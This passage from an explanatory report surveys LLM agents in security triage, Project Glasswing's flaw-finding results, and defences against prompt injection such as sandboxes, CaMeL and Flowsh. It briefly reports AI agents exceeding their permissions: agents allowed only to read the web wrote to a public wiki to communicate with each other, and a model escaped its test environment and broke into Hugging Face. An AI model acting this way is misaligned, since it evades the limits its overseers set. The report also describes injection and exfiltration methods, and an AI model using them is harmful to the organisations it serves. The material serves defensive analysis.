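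A mistake early in an investigation often ruined later answers. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious document from network traffic couldn't analyse it. In a real security operations centre, a report on an intrusion may be 80% correct and still leave out the stolen password that lets the attacker return.

Jajodia and colleagues also set a simpler triage task, in which a model received one alert and the related network traffic and had to classify the alert as real or false. GPT-5 was right on 98 of 100 alerts from one dataset and 34 of 35 from another. GPT-4o mini, which Pandey and Bhujang misled with planted text, got 75 and 18 right. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher on both tasks.

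The 98% score comes from a benchmark that includes the recorded traffic needed to judge each alert. The university's analysts sometimes relied on facts that weren't in any file, so the score doesn't necessarily contradict the practitioners who doubted that models could analyse incidents. Jajodia and colleagues also assume that the evidence is intact, so their results don't cover an attacker who has tampered with it.

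### How usefulness changes with access

eSentire's model had no access to company systems, and it explained commands and tidied up prose. The university's agent had read access, and it gathered the evidence and wrote most of the report. This difference is consistent with access making a model more useful, but the university also had models about three years newer, a different kind of team, and researchers available to adapt the tool. Canale's simulation is better evidence because it removed the records and kept the same model.

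These studies concern only read access. None measured the benefit of letting an agent change a company's systems, although the contests described earlier suggest that a defender with full control can shut an attacker out. The studies therefore support the claim that an agent needs access to records for triage, but they provide little evidence on whether it needs the power to disconnect a machine or disable an account.

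Permission to close alerts gives an agent more power than read access but less than control of systems. The agent can't break anything by closing alerts, but the number it closes determines how much work is left for people. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, ten of them real, and an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert. The table assumes that an agent that drafts reports saves 40% of that time, the middle of the university's estimate, and that an agent that closes alerts performs as well as AWS's. The last column also assumes that every attacker plants text that works 17% of the time, the rate for Gemini 4 in Canale's test.

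| Design | Analysts' time | Real alerts closed unseen, no planted text | Real alerts closed unseen, with planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 167 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Agent drafts a report on every alert | 100 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Agent closes alerts it judges harmless | 46 hours | 0.3 of 10 | About 2 of 10 |

Letting the agent close alerts saves another 54 hours, because people never open 727 of them. It also means an attacker who misleads the agent doesn't have to mislead a person too. With the drafting agent, a person still sees every alert, although a tired analyst may sign a misleading report.

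People make mistakes in all three designs. At the rates AWS gives for human analysts, analysts working without AI would wrongly dismiss 1 to 1.5 of the ten real alerts. The closing agent might therefore be a reasonable choice only for a SOC that can't read all its alerts. These figures come from very different tests, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't predict results in any particular SOC.

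### What deployed systems are allowed to do

Most systems that practitioners describe leave decisions to people. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that practitioners in earlier research also consistently saw AI as an aid to their work and not as an independent actor.

| System | What it reads | What it can do without a person |
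|---|---|---|
| eSentire's chatbot (Singh and colleagues) | What analysts type | Nothing outside the chat |
| University's triage agent (Banstola and colleagues) | Tickets, logs, device owners, outside services | Look things up |
| Senior analyst's triage tool (Nath and colleagues) | Alerts from company computers | Nothing beyond its analysis |
| Another team's triage tool (Nath and colleagues) | Frequent, low-impact alerts | Resolve them, passing unusual ones to a person |
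| A security chief's response system (Nath and colleagues) | Security alerts and related events | Cut off machines, run scans, disable accounts |

Only five of the 325 posts about uses of LLMs described systems that worked with almost no human involvement. The security chief's system has the kind of power that Withers warned an attacker could turn against a company's own staff. Practitioners disagreed about whether this risk is worth taking. One practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said that locking an account by mistake was "not a big deal", because an administrator could unlock it the next day, and that acting too late was more dangerous. Another considered automatic action too risky.

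Large organisations may have less choice about whether to automate. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that the number of alerts made automation essential. The company already used an LLM to handle alerts about people who seem to log in from two distant places in an impossibly short time. Many other interviewees said that competition, or the need to keep up with attackers, was pushing them to adopt LLMs before they had resolved their doubts.

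### Attacks and failures that these studies could have missed

None of these studies was designed to record prompt injection in live operations. Singh and colleagues sorted analysts' questions by wording, subject and task. Banstola and colleagues had 30 categories for what happened on each ticket, including one for invented facts, but none for text planted by an attacker. They report no injection attempts, but a successful one might have looked like an ordinary mistake, or like one of the 38 verdicts of "harmless" that everybody accepted. AWS left testing against injection for future work.

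The teams in these studies are also unlikely to be typical. A SOC has to trust researchers before it lets them see its alerts, and the researchers depend on people there who want the project to succeed. *Non Disruptive Disruption* describes six months inside a corporate SOC that was introducing LLMs, where an internal advocate guided the two researchers. Thurner and colleagues found ten of their 25 interviewees through their own professional contacts and excluded people who had never used an LLM.

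This selection probably makes the assistants look more useful than they are elsewhere, because sceptics and teams with chaotic records are less likely to take part. It may also make them look safer. The university's researchers designed their agent with read-only tools and a local model, and an ethics board reviewed the project. A company that gave an agent an administrator's password to save time would have good reason to keep researchers out, especially if something had already gone wrong.

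## What happened when defenders were given privileged access to models and code

A software company can read its own source code, which outsiders often can't. In 2026 AI developers also gave some of these companies early access to models that could search code for flaws far better than any the public could buy. Public records of disclosed flaws give some idea of what the companies gained.

### Project Glasswing

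On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic, would use it for defence. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

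Given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests the guesses and writes a report with a working exploit. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

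Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

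These figures come from the model's developer and its partners, and they don't show what the partners would have found anyway.

### A comparison with firms that couldn't join

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 paper by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, examines all 176,384 flaws added between January 2024 and October 2026 to the international register that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier. It also includes 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. Mosk matched each flaw to the firm whose product it affected.

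The Glasswing group consists of the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could have joined Glasswing.

The method is called difference-in-differences. If disclosures triple in the group with access and rise by half in the group without it, the estimated effect of access is a doubling, because 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. This comparison removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as size, and of anything that affects both equally. It assumes that, without access, disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate. The main window covers the six months before the launch and the six months after.

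| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Compared with | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosed flaws | Chinese firms | Up about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month |
| High-impact flaws | Chinese firms | Up about 150%, or 23 more per firm each month |
| Flaws an attacker can exploit remotely without an account | Chinese firms | Roughly doubled |
| Share exploited within one month | Chinese firms | Down about two thirds, from 1.4% |
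| Share exploited within three months | Large non-Chinese firms | Down about two thirds, from 1.9% |
| Number exploited within three months | Large non-Chinese firms | No detectable change |
| Time vendors took to fix reported flaws | Other vendors | No detectable slowdown |

A flaw is "high-impact" here if it could do more damage than the median flaw in the register, so the term covers more than rare disasters.

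The average Glasswing firm's disclosures rose from 29 a month to 116. The estimated increase of 120% is lower because it subtracts the growth at Chinese firms and gives each firm equal weight, whereas Google and Microsoft dominate the raw total. With Google excluded, the estimate is still that disclosures doubled. Disclosures also roughly doubled for flaws that can't be found without understanding what the program is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check, so the increase wasn't limited to memory errors, which a model can confirm by making the program crash.

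Most of the additional flaws seem to have been new discoveries rather than old ones the firms had known about but not published. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and disclosures that had waited more than three months didn't increase.

### Did access cause the increase?

Anthropic chose the firms in Glasswing, and the Chinese firms they were compared with are an imperfect match. The Chinese firms disclose far fewer flaws, and two router makers account for a large share of those. Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they share abroad. If China had tightened these rules in April, the comparison would have made Glasswing look better than it was. Mosk found no sign of this, since Chinese firms published more flaws in their own products after the launch. A test that pretended the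 launch had happened a year earlier found no effect.

Anthropic's terms also exclude Russian firms, and adding them did not change the result. This is weak further evidence, because the nine Russian firms had only ten disclosed flaws between them in the period.

Large non-Chinese firms such as Intel and Adobe are a more natural comparison. Relative to 26 of these firms, the estimated increase was only about 40%, with borderline statistical significance. But this comparison had to stop in May, because some of the firms may have gained access in June. The increase relative to Chinese firms also started small, at about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, so the shorter period may explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

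The non-Chinese group may also have included firms that already had the model. Cloudflare is one of the 26, and Anthropic names it as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview by May. Including such firms would make the effect look smaller than it was.

Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onwards, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. That adjustment may overcorrect, because the partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. The study compares firms that had a very strong model with firms that had weaker ones, so it can't show what AI adds compared with no AI.

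The records also name many of the people who found the flaws. The Glasswing firms' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per firm to 32, which accounts for about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54, although independent researchers had no access to the model. Some of these reports may have come from other Glasswing members, but many probably came from people using public models or paying more attention to these products. The eightfold rise in the firms' own discoveries is therefore better evidence that the model helped than the overall rise. It seems fairly certain that the model increased discoveries, but much less certain by how much.

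Outside researchers also changed where they looked for flaws. After the project began, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, while their reports on other vendors' products rose to about 2.5 times the earlier level. Newcomers more than replaced them. Mosk warns that part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. But if researchers moved because the easily found flaws were gone, firms without the model benefited too.

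### Fewer exploited flaws, or just more flaws?

The fall in the share of flaws exploited does not show that attacks fell, because the share also falls when firms disclose more flaws. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed roughly 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. If the firms disclose 830 flaws a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.8%. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the decline in the share as "suggestive rather than established".

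The unchanged number of recorded attacks is still useful evidence, because publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, and twice as many disclosures could have led to many more attacks. Researchers and others did publish more exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws, roughly in proportion to the extra disclosures, but recorded attacks didn't increase too. The numbers are so small, though, that Mosk can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

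If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually drop. A zero-day here is a flaw that attackers were already exploiting when it became public. The Glasswing firms still had about four zero-days a month. Attackers had probably developed many of the exploits they used in mid-2026 before the launch, so a benefit might take longer to appear.

Disclosure counts can also miss most of what a company finds. Cloudflare disclosed about one flaw a month over the summer, according to the register, despite the 2,000 bugs it had reported to Anthropic. Cloudflare runs most of its own software, so it can usually fix a bug without customers installing anything and has little reason to publish an identifier. The study would record almost no benefit for a company like this, even if it had found many bugs.

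### Finding flaws is no longer the slow part

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to the May update, few of the resulting reports had led to fixes.

| Stage, for flaws of high or critical severity | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
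| Reported to maintainers, some without a prior check | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public, so the share was likely to rise. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies using a less capable public model, Claude Opus 4.7, on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could change the code themselves, whereas Anthropic had to persuade volunteers to do it.

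Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain the problem as a series of costs. Somebody has to search for flaws, check each report, prepare a fix, and review and release it. The cost of an accepted fix is

(search + checking + preparing fixes + review) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine).

AI has mainly reduced the first cost. In an earlier project with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as security flaws. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that an expert would need half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000.

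If the search cost $10,000 and the checking $20,000, each genuine flaw would cost about $1,360 before the fix. If the search were free, each would still cost about $910. A more accurate model helps more, because people waste less time on false reports. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the severe flaws they checked among those reported by Mythos Preview, though they used a different test from Mozilla's. But a more accurate model also finds more genuine flaws that someone has to fix.

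Pesoli and colleagues want whoever runs the search to check the results and write a candidate patch before contacting maintainers. They would judge such projects by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. They also argue that companies should pay for this work on the open-source software they depend on, because volunteers otherwise do it on evenings and weekends.

The apparent lack of a slowdown in Mosk's study is compatible with this because the study counts only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed, not those still waiting in a queue. The estimated increase is about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic's wider group of partners had found over 10,000 severe flaws by late May. The two figures cover different firms, and some flaws never need disclosing, but the gap suggests a large backlog.

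AI can also fix some flaws. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent two years running a contest for systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Team Atlanta won. The systems are available as open source. Together, the seven finalists found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, according to the ACTION AI Institute, whose research one finalist used. Any single system may have found far fewer.

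In The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, the contest's manager says that finding a flaw may help a system write a patch where other methods struggle. If so, a patch is easiest to produce while the system still has the evidence it used to find the flaw. The organisers reserved a further $1.4 million for teams that could show they had used their systems in critical infrastructure, which is a harder test than repairing planted flaws.

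A patch protects only the people who install it. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count of 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. That evidence dated from the day of disclosure or earlier for 29% of the flaws and came later for the other 71%, where customers who had installed a fix quickly might have avoided the attack. Mosk's data show when vendors released fixes but not when customers installed them.

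### Own code is mostly trusted text

Glasswing combined privileged access to a model with privileged access to code, but the study measures only the effect of the model, because the Glasswing firms and the Chinese firms could all read their own source code. To measure how much access to code helps, researchers would have to give the same model to people who can read the code and people who can't.

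The study also provides little evidence about prompt injection. When a firm searched its own products, its staff had written most of what the model read, so an attacker had few places to plant text. There were some, because commercial products contain outside libraries and Glasswing partners also searched open-source code. But Mosk counted flaws in products and attacks on them, not cases in which someone misled a firm's agent or stole code through it, so a partner could have had such an incident without it affecting the study's numbers.

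The result is strong evidence against a general claim that privileged access does defenders more harm than good, because reviewing one's own code offers a large benefit with little exposure. It can't settle the question for triage, where the agent has to read what attackers write. The AI Now Institute's demonstration with a poisoned library is an intermediate case, because the user asked for a code review but a stranger had written some of the code.

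Anthropic mentions one case closer to triage. At a partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The model helped despite this deception, but one success doesn't show how often it would mistake such fraud for a legitimate request.

### Who gets access

Giving defenders a capable model before attackers can use it is called differential access. The developer has to decide how dangerous the model is, which defenders protect the most people, and whether those defenders can keep the model safe. Anthropic first gave access to a small group whose software runs almost everywhere. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new members,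 a major attack on that member alone could affect over 100 million people.

OpenAI opened its programme to more people from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes plans to give a less restricted model to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed identity checks. Such programmes also let defenders do legitimate security work that the developers' own safeguards would otherwise block. By August many defenders were finding that leading models refused such work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

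Anthropic's rules have since become more like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, all of which include recent Mythos models:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users |
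| Specialized | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. An independent researcher, who had no chance of joining Glasswing in April, can now apply with a passport and a phone. Organisations must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least weekly. These conditions make sense because a thief with an approved team's key would get a model with fewer restrictions. But they exclude many of the organisations that most need help. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication.

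Another approach gives customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, Anthropic's code-scanning product has run on Claude Mythos 5, and other security companies are building the model into their own products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that a customer receives a list of flaws or suggested patches but can't ask the model for an exploit. This limits what a malicious customer can do and suits a small firm that has no security researchers. It doesn't by itself protect the model from hostile text in whatever it scans.

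The developers still decide who qualifies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Pesoli and colleagues add that when only a few companies can use a model, outsiders can't check how many of its reports are false or how much work it creates for maintainers. Chinese and Russian firms remain excluded altogether, so the routers and phones they sell to people in many other countries may keep flaws that a stronger model could have found.

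### How long a head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI reached that level sooner, closing the gap on ExploitBench, a test of how well models turn known flaws into working attacks.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it at first | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Selected defenders | 57.2 |
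| GPT-5.5 | April | The public, with restrictions | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | The public, with restrictions | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Anyone, as an open-weight model | 21.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Selected defenders, then paying customers | 100 |

The first four scores are from Mosk's paper and the last from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, so the test conditions may differ. Even so, a much stronger model was on sale to the public five months after Glasswing began. Members of OpenAI's defenders' programme got GPT-6 Astra only days before ordinary subscribers, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

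Defenders kept some of their lead because OpenAI blocked the public version from writing exploits and reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. That protection lasts only if the safeguards hold and nobody releases an equally capable model without them. Attackers are most likely to catch up through open-weight models, the best of which Britain's AI Security Institute estimated to be four to seven months behind.

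A large software company can search its products and fix what it finds in a few months, but the fixes take far longer to reach everyone. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to install a fix, so many hospitals will still be running the old code when attackers have models as good as Mythos Preview.

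## Designs that limit what a misled agent can do

Organisations that take months to install fixes depend on catching intruders, the job in which AI agents read the most hostile text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic thinks better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with each new permission. Claude now routinely has enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, which the company would have refused to give it a year earlier.

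Filters and model training make planted text less likely to mislead an agent, while tighter permissions, sandboxes and designs that keep hostile text away from powerful tools reduce the damage when it does. A few of these designs rule out certain kinds of damage even if the model does whatever the attacker wants.

### Filters and model training

A filter checks text before the agent reads it and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection. Training changes the agent's model so that it sticks to the user's task when a document tells it to do something else. Both are fairly easy to add. Pandey and Bhujang tested marked fields, keyword filters and fixed answers on security logs because a company can use these defenses without retraining a model or changing its log system.

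Neither method guarantees protection, because both depend on recognising an attack, and an attacker can keep rewriting the text. An adaptive evaluation tests this weakness by letting the tester adjust the attack to the defence. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences this way in 2025. The original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of the twelve, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A filter that is itself a language model is also vulnerable to injection.

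Training has improved since then. Attacks reused from Gray Swan's public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, though this may overstate how close the problem is to being solved. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested seven models against a much stronger attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out an ordinary request and the attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario between them. The researchers turned off the Gemini models' outside defences to test how well the models resisted on their own.

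Gemini 4 Argon did best, holding out in 87 of the 100 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after all 320. Three open-weight models held out in one scenario each.

The attackers in those results also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Attackers using weaker models, including open-weight ones, succeeded in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries, so training protects a company well until attackers get a model as good as its own.

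The test was harsher than most real attacks. The attacker could see how the model responded to each try, which an outsider usually can't, and the unrelated actions were harmless, so the model had less reason to refuse them. But the test covered only planted instructions, and a triage agent also has to deal with planted evidence.

### Fewer permissions, for less time

A separate program can enforce least privilege on an agent by checking every tool call against rules for the current task. Permissions can also expire. When an alert arrives, for example, the company's software could let the agent read the records of only the account and machine involved, for ten minutes. A misled agent then couldn't browse the rest of the directory, and a stolen access key would soon stop working. However, if the agent discovers that the intruder has moved to a second machine, it has to ask for more access and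 wait.

The rules for a general-purpose assistant are hard to write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, contrasts agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change partway through, so someone or something must work out the right permissions each time.

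Triage is more like the phone app, because the same few kinds of alert arrive every day and an engineer can decide in advance what each kind requires.

A system called Progent has a language model write the rules for each task, and ordinary code then enforces them. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents handle tasks like email, banking and travel. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. It was no higher when they adapted the attack to the defence, at 2.6%. However, they used only one handwritten attack template, and a more determined attacker might do better.

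Rules like these work best when each tool does one well-defined thing. Many agents instead write free-form commands for a shell, the text interface through which people and programs control a computer. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to such an agent, limiting it to commands on a list derived from its task. On three of the four models with usable measurements, the agent completed 64% to 75% fewer tasks. This was the benchmark's own adaptation, so a better one might let the agent complete more. But a command can start other programs and access many files, so its effects are hard to judge from its text.

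A rule can also mistakenly allow too much. The position paper describes how Claude Code once asked for approval before running most commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running a common network-testing command, which an attacker could use to send secrets out.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox confines every program the agent runs, regardless of how the command is written. The operating system allows those programs to access a few folders and perhaps a few internet addresses, and blocks the rest. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write to its working folder and denies network access by default. InfoQ (2026) reports that the sandbox cut requests for human approval by 84%, so the restriction let the agent work more independently.

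In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) compared three sandboxes in a worst-case test. They assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model did once planted text reached it, which separates the sandbox's protection from the model's resistance. The agent ran on GPT-6.2 Sol, did each of 17 office tasks and 89 shell tasks three times, and couldn't ask a person for approval.

| Sandbox | Office tasks completed | Shell tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
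|---|---|---|---|
| Lax: allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard: common websites only, key settings protected | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict: files are read-only, almost no network | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |

The standard sandbox stopped most attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 18 percentage points. The three successful attempts all repeated the same attack, which changed a settings file that the sandbox didn't protect. The strict sandbox stopped every attack, but it also prevented the agent from saving files, which made the agent nearly useless for shell work.

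A fixed sandbox can't do much better because its rules don't take into account what the agent has read. Fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but the address can contain a stolen password, and a sandbox that allows the website allows both kinds of request. Even permission to read the web can let an agent write to it. The researchers cite a case in which OpenAI's agents, allowed only to read web pages, wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents.

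Sandboxes also have flaws. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face first got out of its test environment, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to infrastructure the environment shared with other systems.

### Keeping hostile text away from the agent that acts

Willison proposed a different approach in 2023, called the dual LLM pattern. One model plans the work and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes the second model's answers to the steps that use them, without showing them to the first model.

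Kim, Choi and Lee built an early version that replaces each piece of untrusted text with an identification number, so the trusted agent can say "summarise item 7" without reading item 7. On AgentDojo, no attack against it succeeded, and it completed 55.7% of tasks while resisting attack, compared with 27.8% for an ordinary agent.

Under this design, an attacker's text can't change which tools the agent uses, but it can still cause the reading model to give a false answer. If the user asks the agent to email a summary of the news, an attacker who wrote one of the articles can get a false claim or a phishing link into the summary, and the agent will send it.

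### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning" and refers to the capabilities that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes.

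1. The planning model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to the colleague.
2. A separate interpreter runs the program line by line. It gives the notes to the reading model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter tags the summary with its source and a list of who may see it. Anything made from the summary inherits the tags.
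4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rules. If the colleague isn't allowed to see the notes, it blocks the email.

An attacker who wrote part of the notes can distort the summary but can't add a second recipient, because the program was finished before any model read the notes. This guarantee is much stronger than a filter's because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

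The drawback is that the agent has to plan before it sees the data. Narisetty and colleagues cite the original results, in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks and an unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as much text. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss on a different set of professional tasks, averaging 21.6 percentage points over five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These researchers had switched off the rules in step 4, so the losses they measured come from planning in advance and would probably be larger with the rules on.

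Better models may continue to reduce the loss, but some jobs don't suit a fixed plan. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. None was secure, useful and fast at the same time. Some cost up to three times as much as an unprotected agent, and some refused complicated tasks. An investigation is often this kind of task, because the analyst chooses which log to open next based on what the last one contained.

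#### When one agent gives work to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. The first agent correctly treats a stranger's text as data, but then includes it in a request to a second agent, which treats every request as coming from its user. The researchers call this boundary laundering. Something similar happened in Tenet's demonstration with Sentry, where one assistant repeated an attacker's suggested fix and the coding agent trusted it.

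Their solution gives agents two channels for talking to each other, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the two channels. On the professional tasks mentioned above, agents with the two channels completed only 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks on average than agents that each used CaMeL separately. For the two strongest models, the difference was less than one point.

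These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. Narisetty and colleagues warn that almost all designs of this kind have been tested only against fixed attacks. The twelve defences that later failed also got their good results in such tests. These designs give an attacker fewer openings, because the checks are ordinary code and don't respond to persuasion. But a programmer can still write a bad rule or mark an untrustworthy source as trusted.

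#### Tracking data through a shell

*INFUSE* found that a CaMeL-style control barely changed the success rate of attacks on an agent that writes shell commands. Kim, Trampert and colleagues designed Flowsh for such agents. Flowsh runs each command without trying to predict what it will do, tracks which files and websites the command reads, and holds back the command's effects until it has checked them.

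Flowsh labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or confidential. A command gets the most restrictive labels of everything it and the agent have read. Flowsh then applies two main rules. A command influenced by untrusted data can't change protected files. It also can't send confidential data to anyone who isn't already allowed to read it. If a command breaks a rule, Flowsh discards the change or blocks the request, unless a person approves it.

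In the worst-case test described above, none of 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh. Without approvals, the agent completed 58.8% of the office tasks and 61.8% of the shell tasks. Nearly all of the loss on office tasks came from one kind of task. So Flowsh was as secure as the strict sandbox in this test and far more useful, especially for shell work.

| Data the office task needed | Completed without approvals | Completed with a perfect approver |
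|---|---|---|
| Trusted data only | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Some untrusted data, all of it public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential data | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

The last row is the combination that a triage agent faces, but the fall to 22% probably overstates the harm to the defender. In 18 of the 21 failures, Flowsh had stopped the agent from sending something to an outside party or from using a tool that needed approval. A triage agent mostly reports to analysts who are already allowed to read the records, so the rule about confidential data wouldn't block it as often.

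Tasks took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh than with the lax sandbox and used 17% to 55% more text. A typical office task took about 65 seconds instead of 52. Flowsh also can't support programs that keep running after a command ends. This limitation caused 21 of its 86 failures on shell tasks when a perfect approver was available.

Over-tainting is a problem for all these systems. After an agent reads one untrusted line, the system may treat all of the agent's later steps as suspect, even those unrelated to that line. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says that researchers still need principled ways to relax labels when it is safe. Security logs make this harder, because the company's software writes some parts of an entry and a stranger writes others. Flowsh labels whole files, so it would have to treat the entire log as untrusted. A triage system would need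 to label each field.

### What a triage agent can give up

In the example from the opening section, an outsider's request to a company's web server raises an alert, and the agent has to decide whether the alert is real. It can do this with very few permissions.

Canale's triage model couldn't search for anything, run anything or contact anyone. Ordinary software selected the events and company records that the model saw, and cut long text to 400 characters. The model returned a verdict, a confidence level, the identifiers of the events it relied on, and a summary of at most two sentences.

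This is the dual LLM pattern without the planning model. An engineer can write the plan once, because it hardly changes from one alert to the next. A single model still reads both confidential records and hostile text, so the design doesn't refute that part of the necessity claim. But the model can't do anything with the records except mention them in its summary.

| Permission | Can the agent lose it? | What this prevents | What it costs |
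|---|---|---|---|
| Changing settings or disabling accounts | Yes | Takeovers like Ghostjacking | A person or another system has to contain the attack |
| Running its own commands | Yes | An attacker's program running on company machines | The agent can't analyse unusual evidence with its own scripts |
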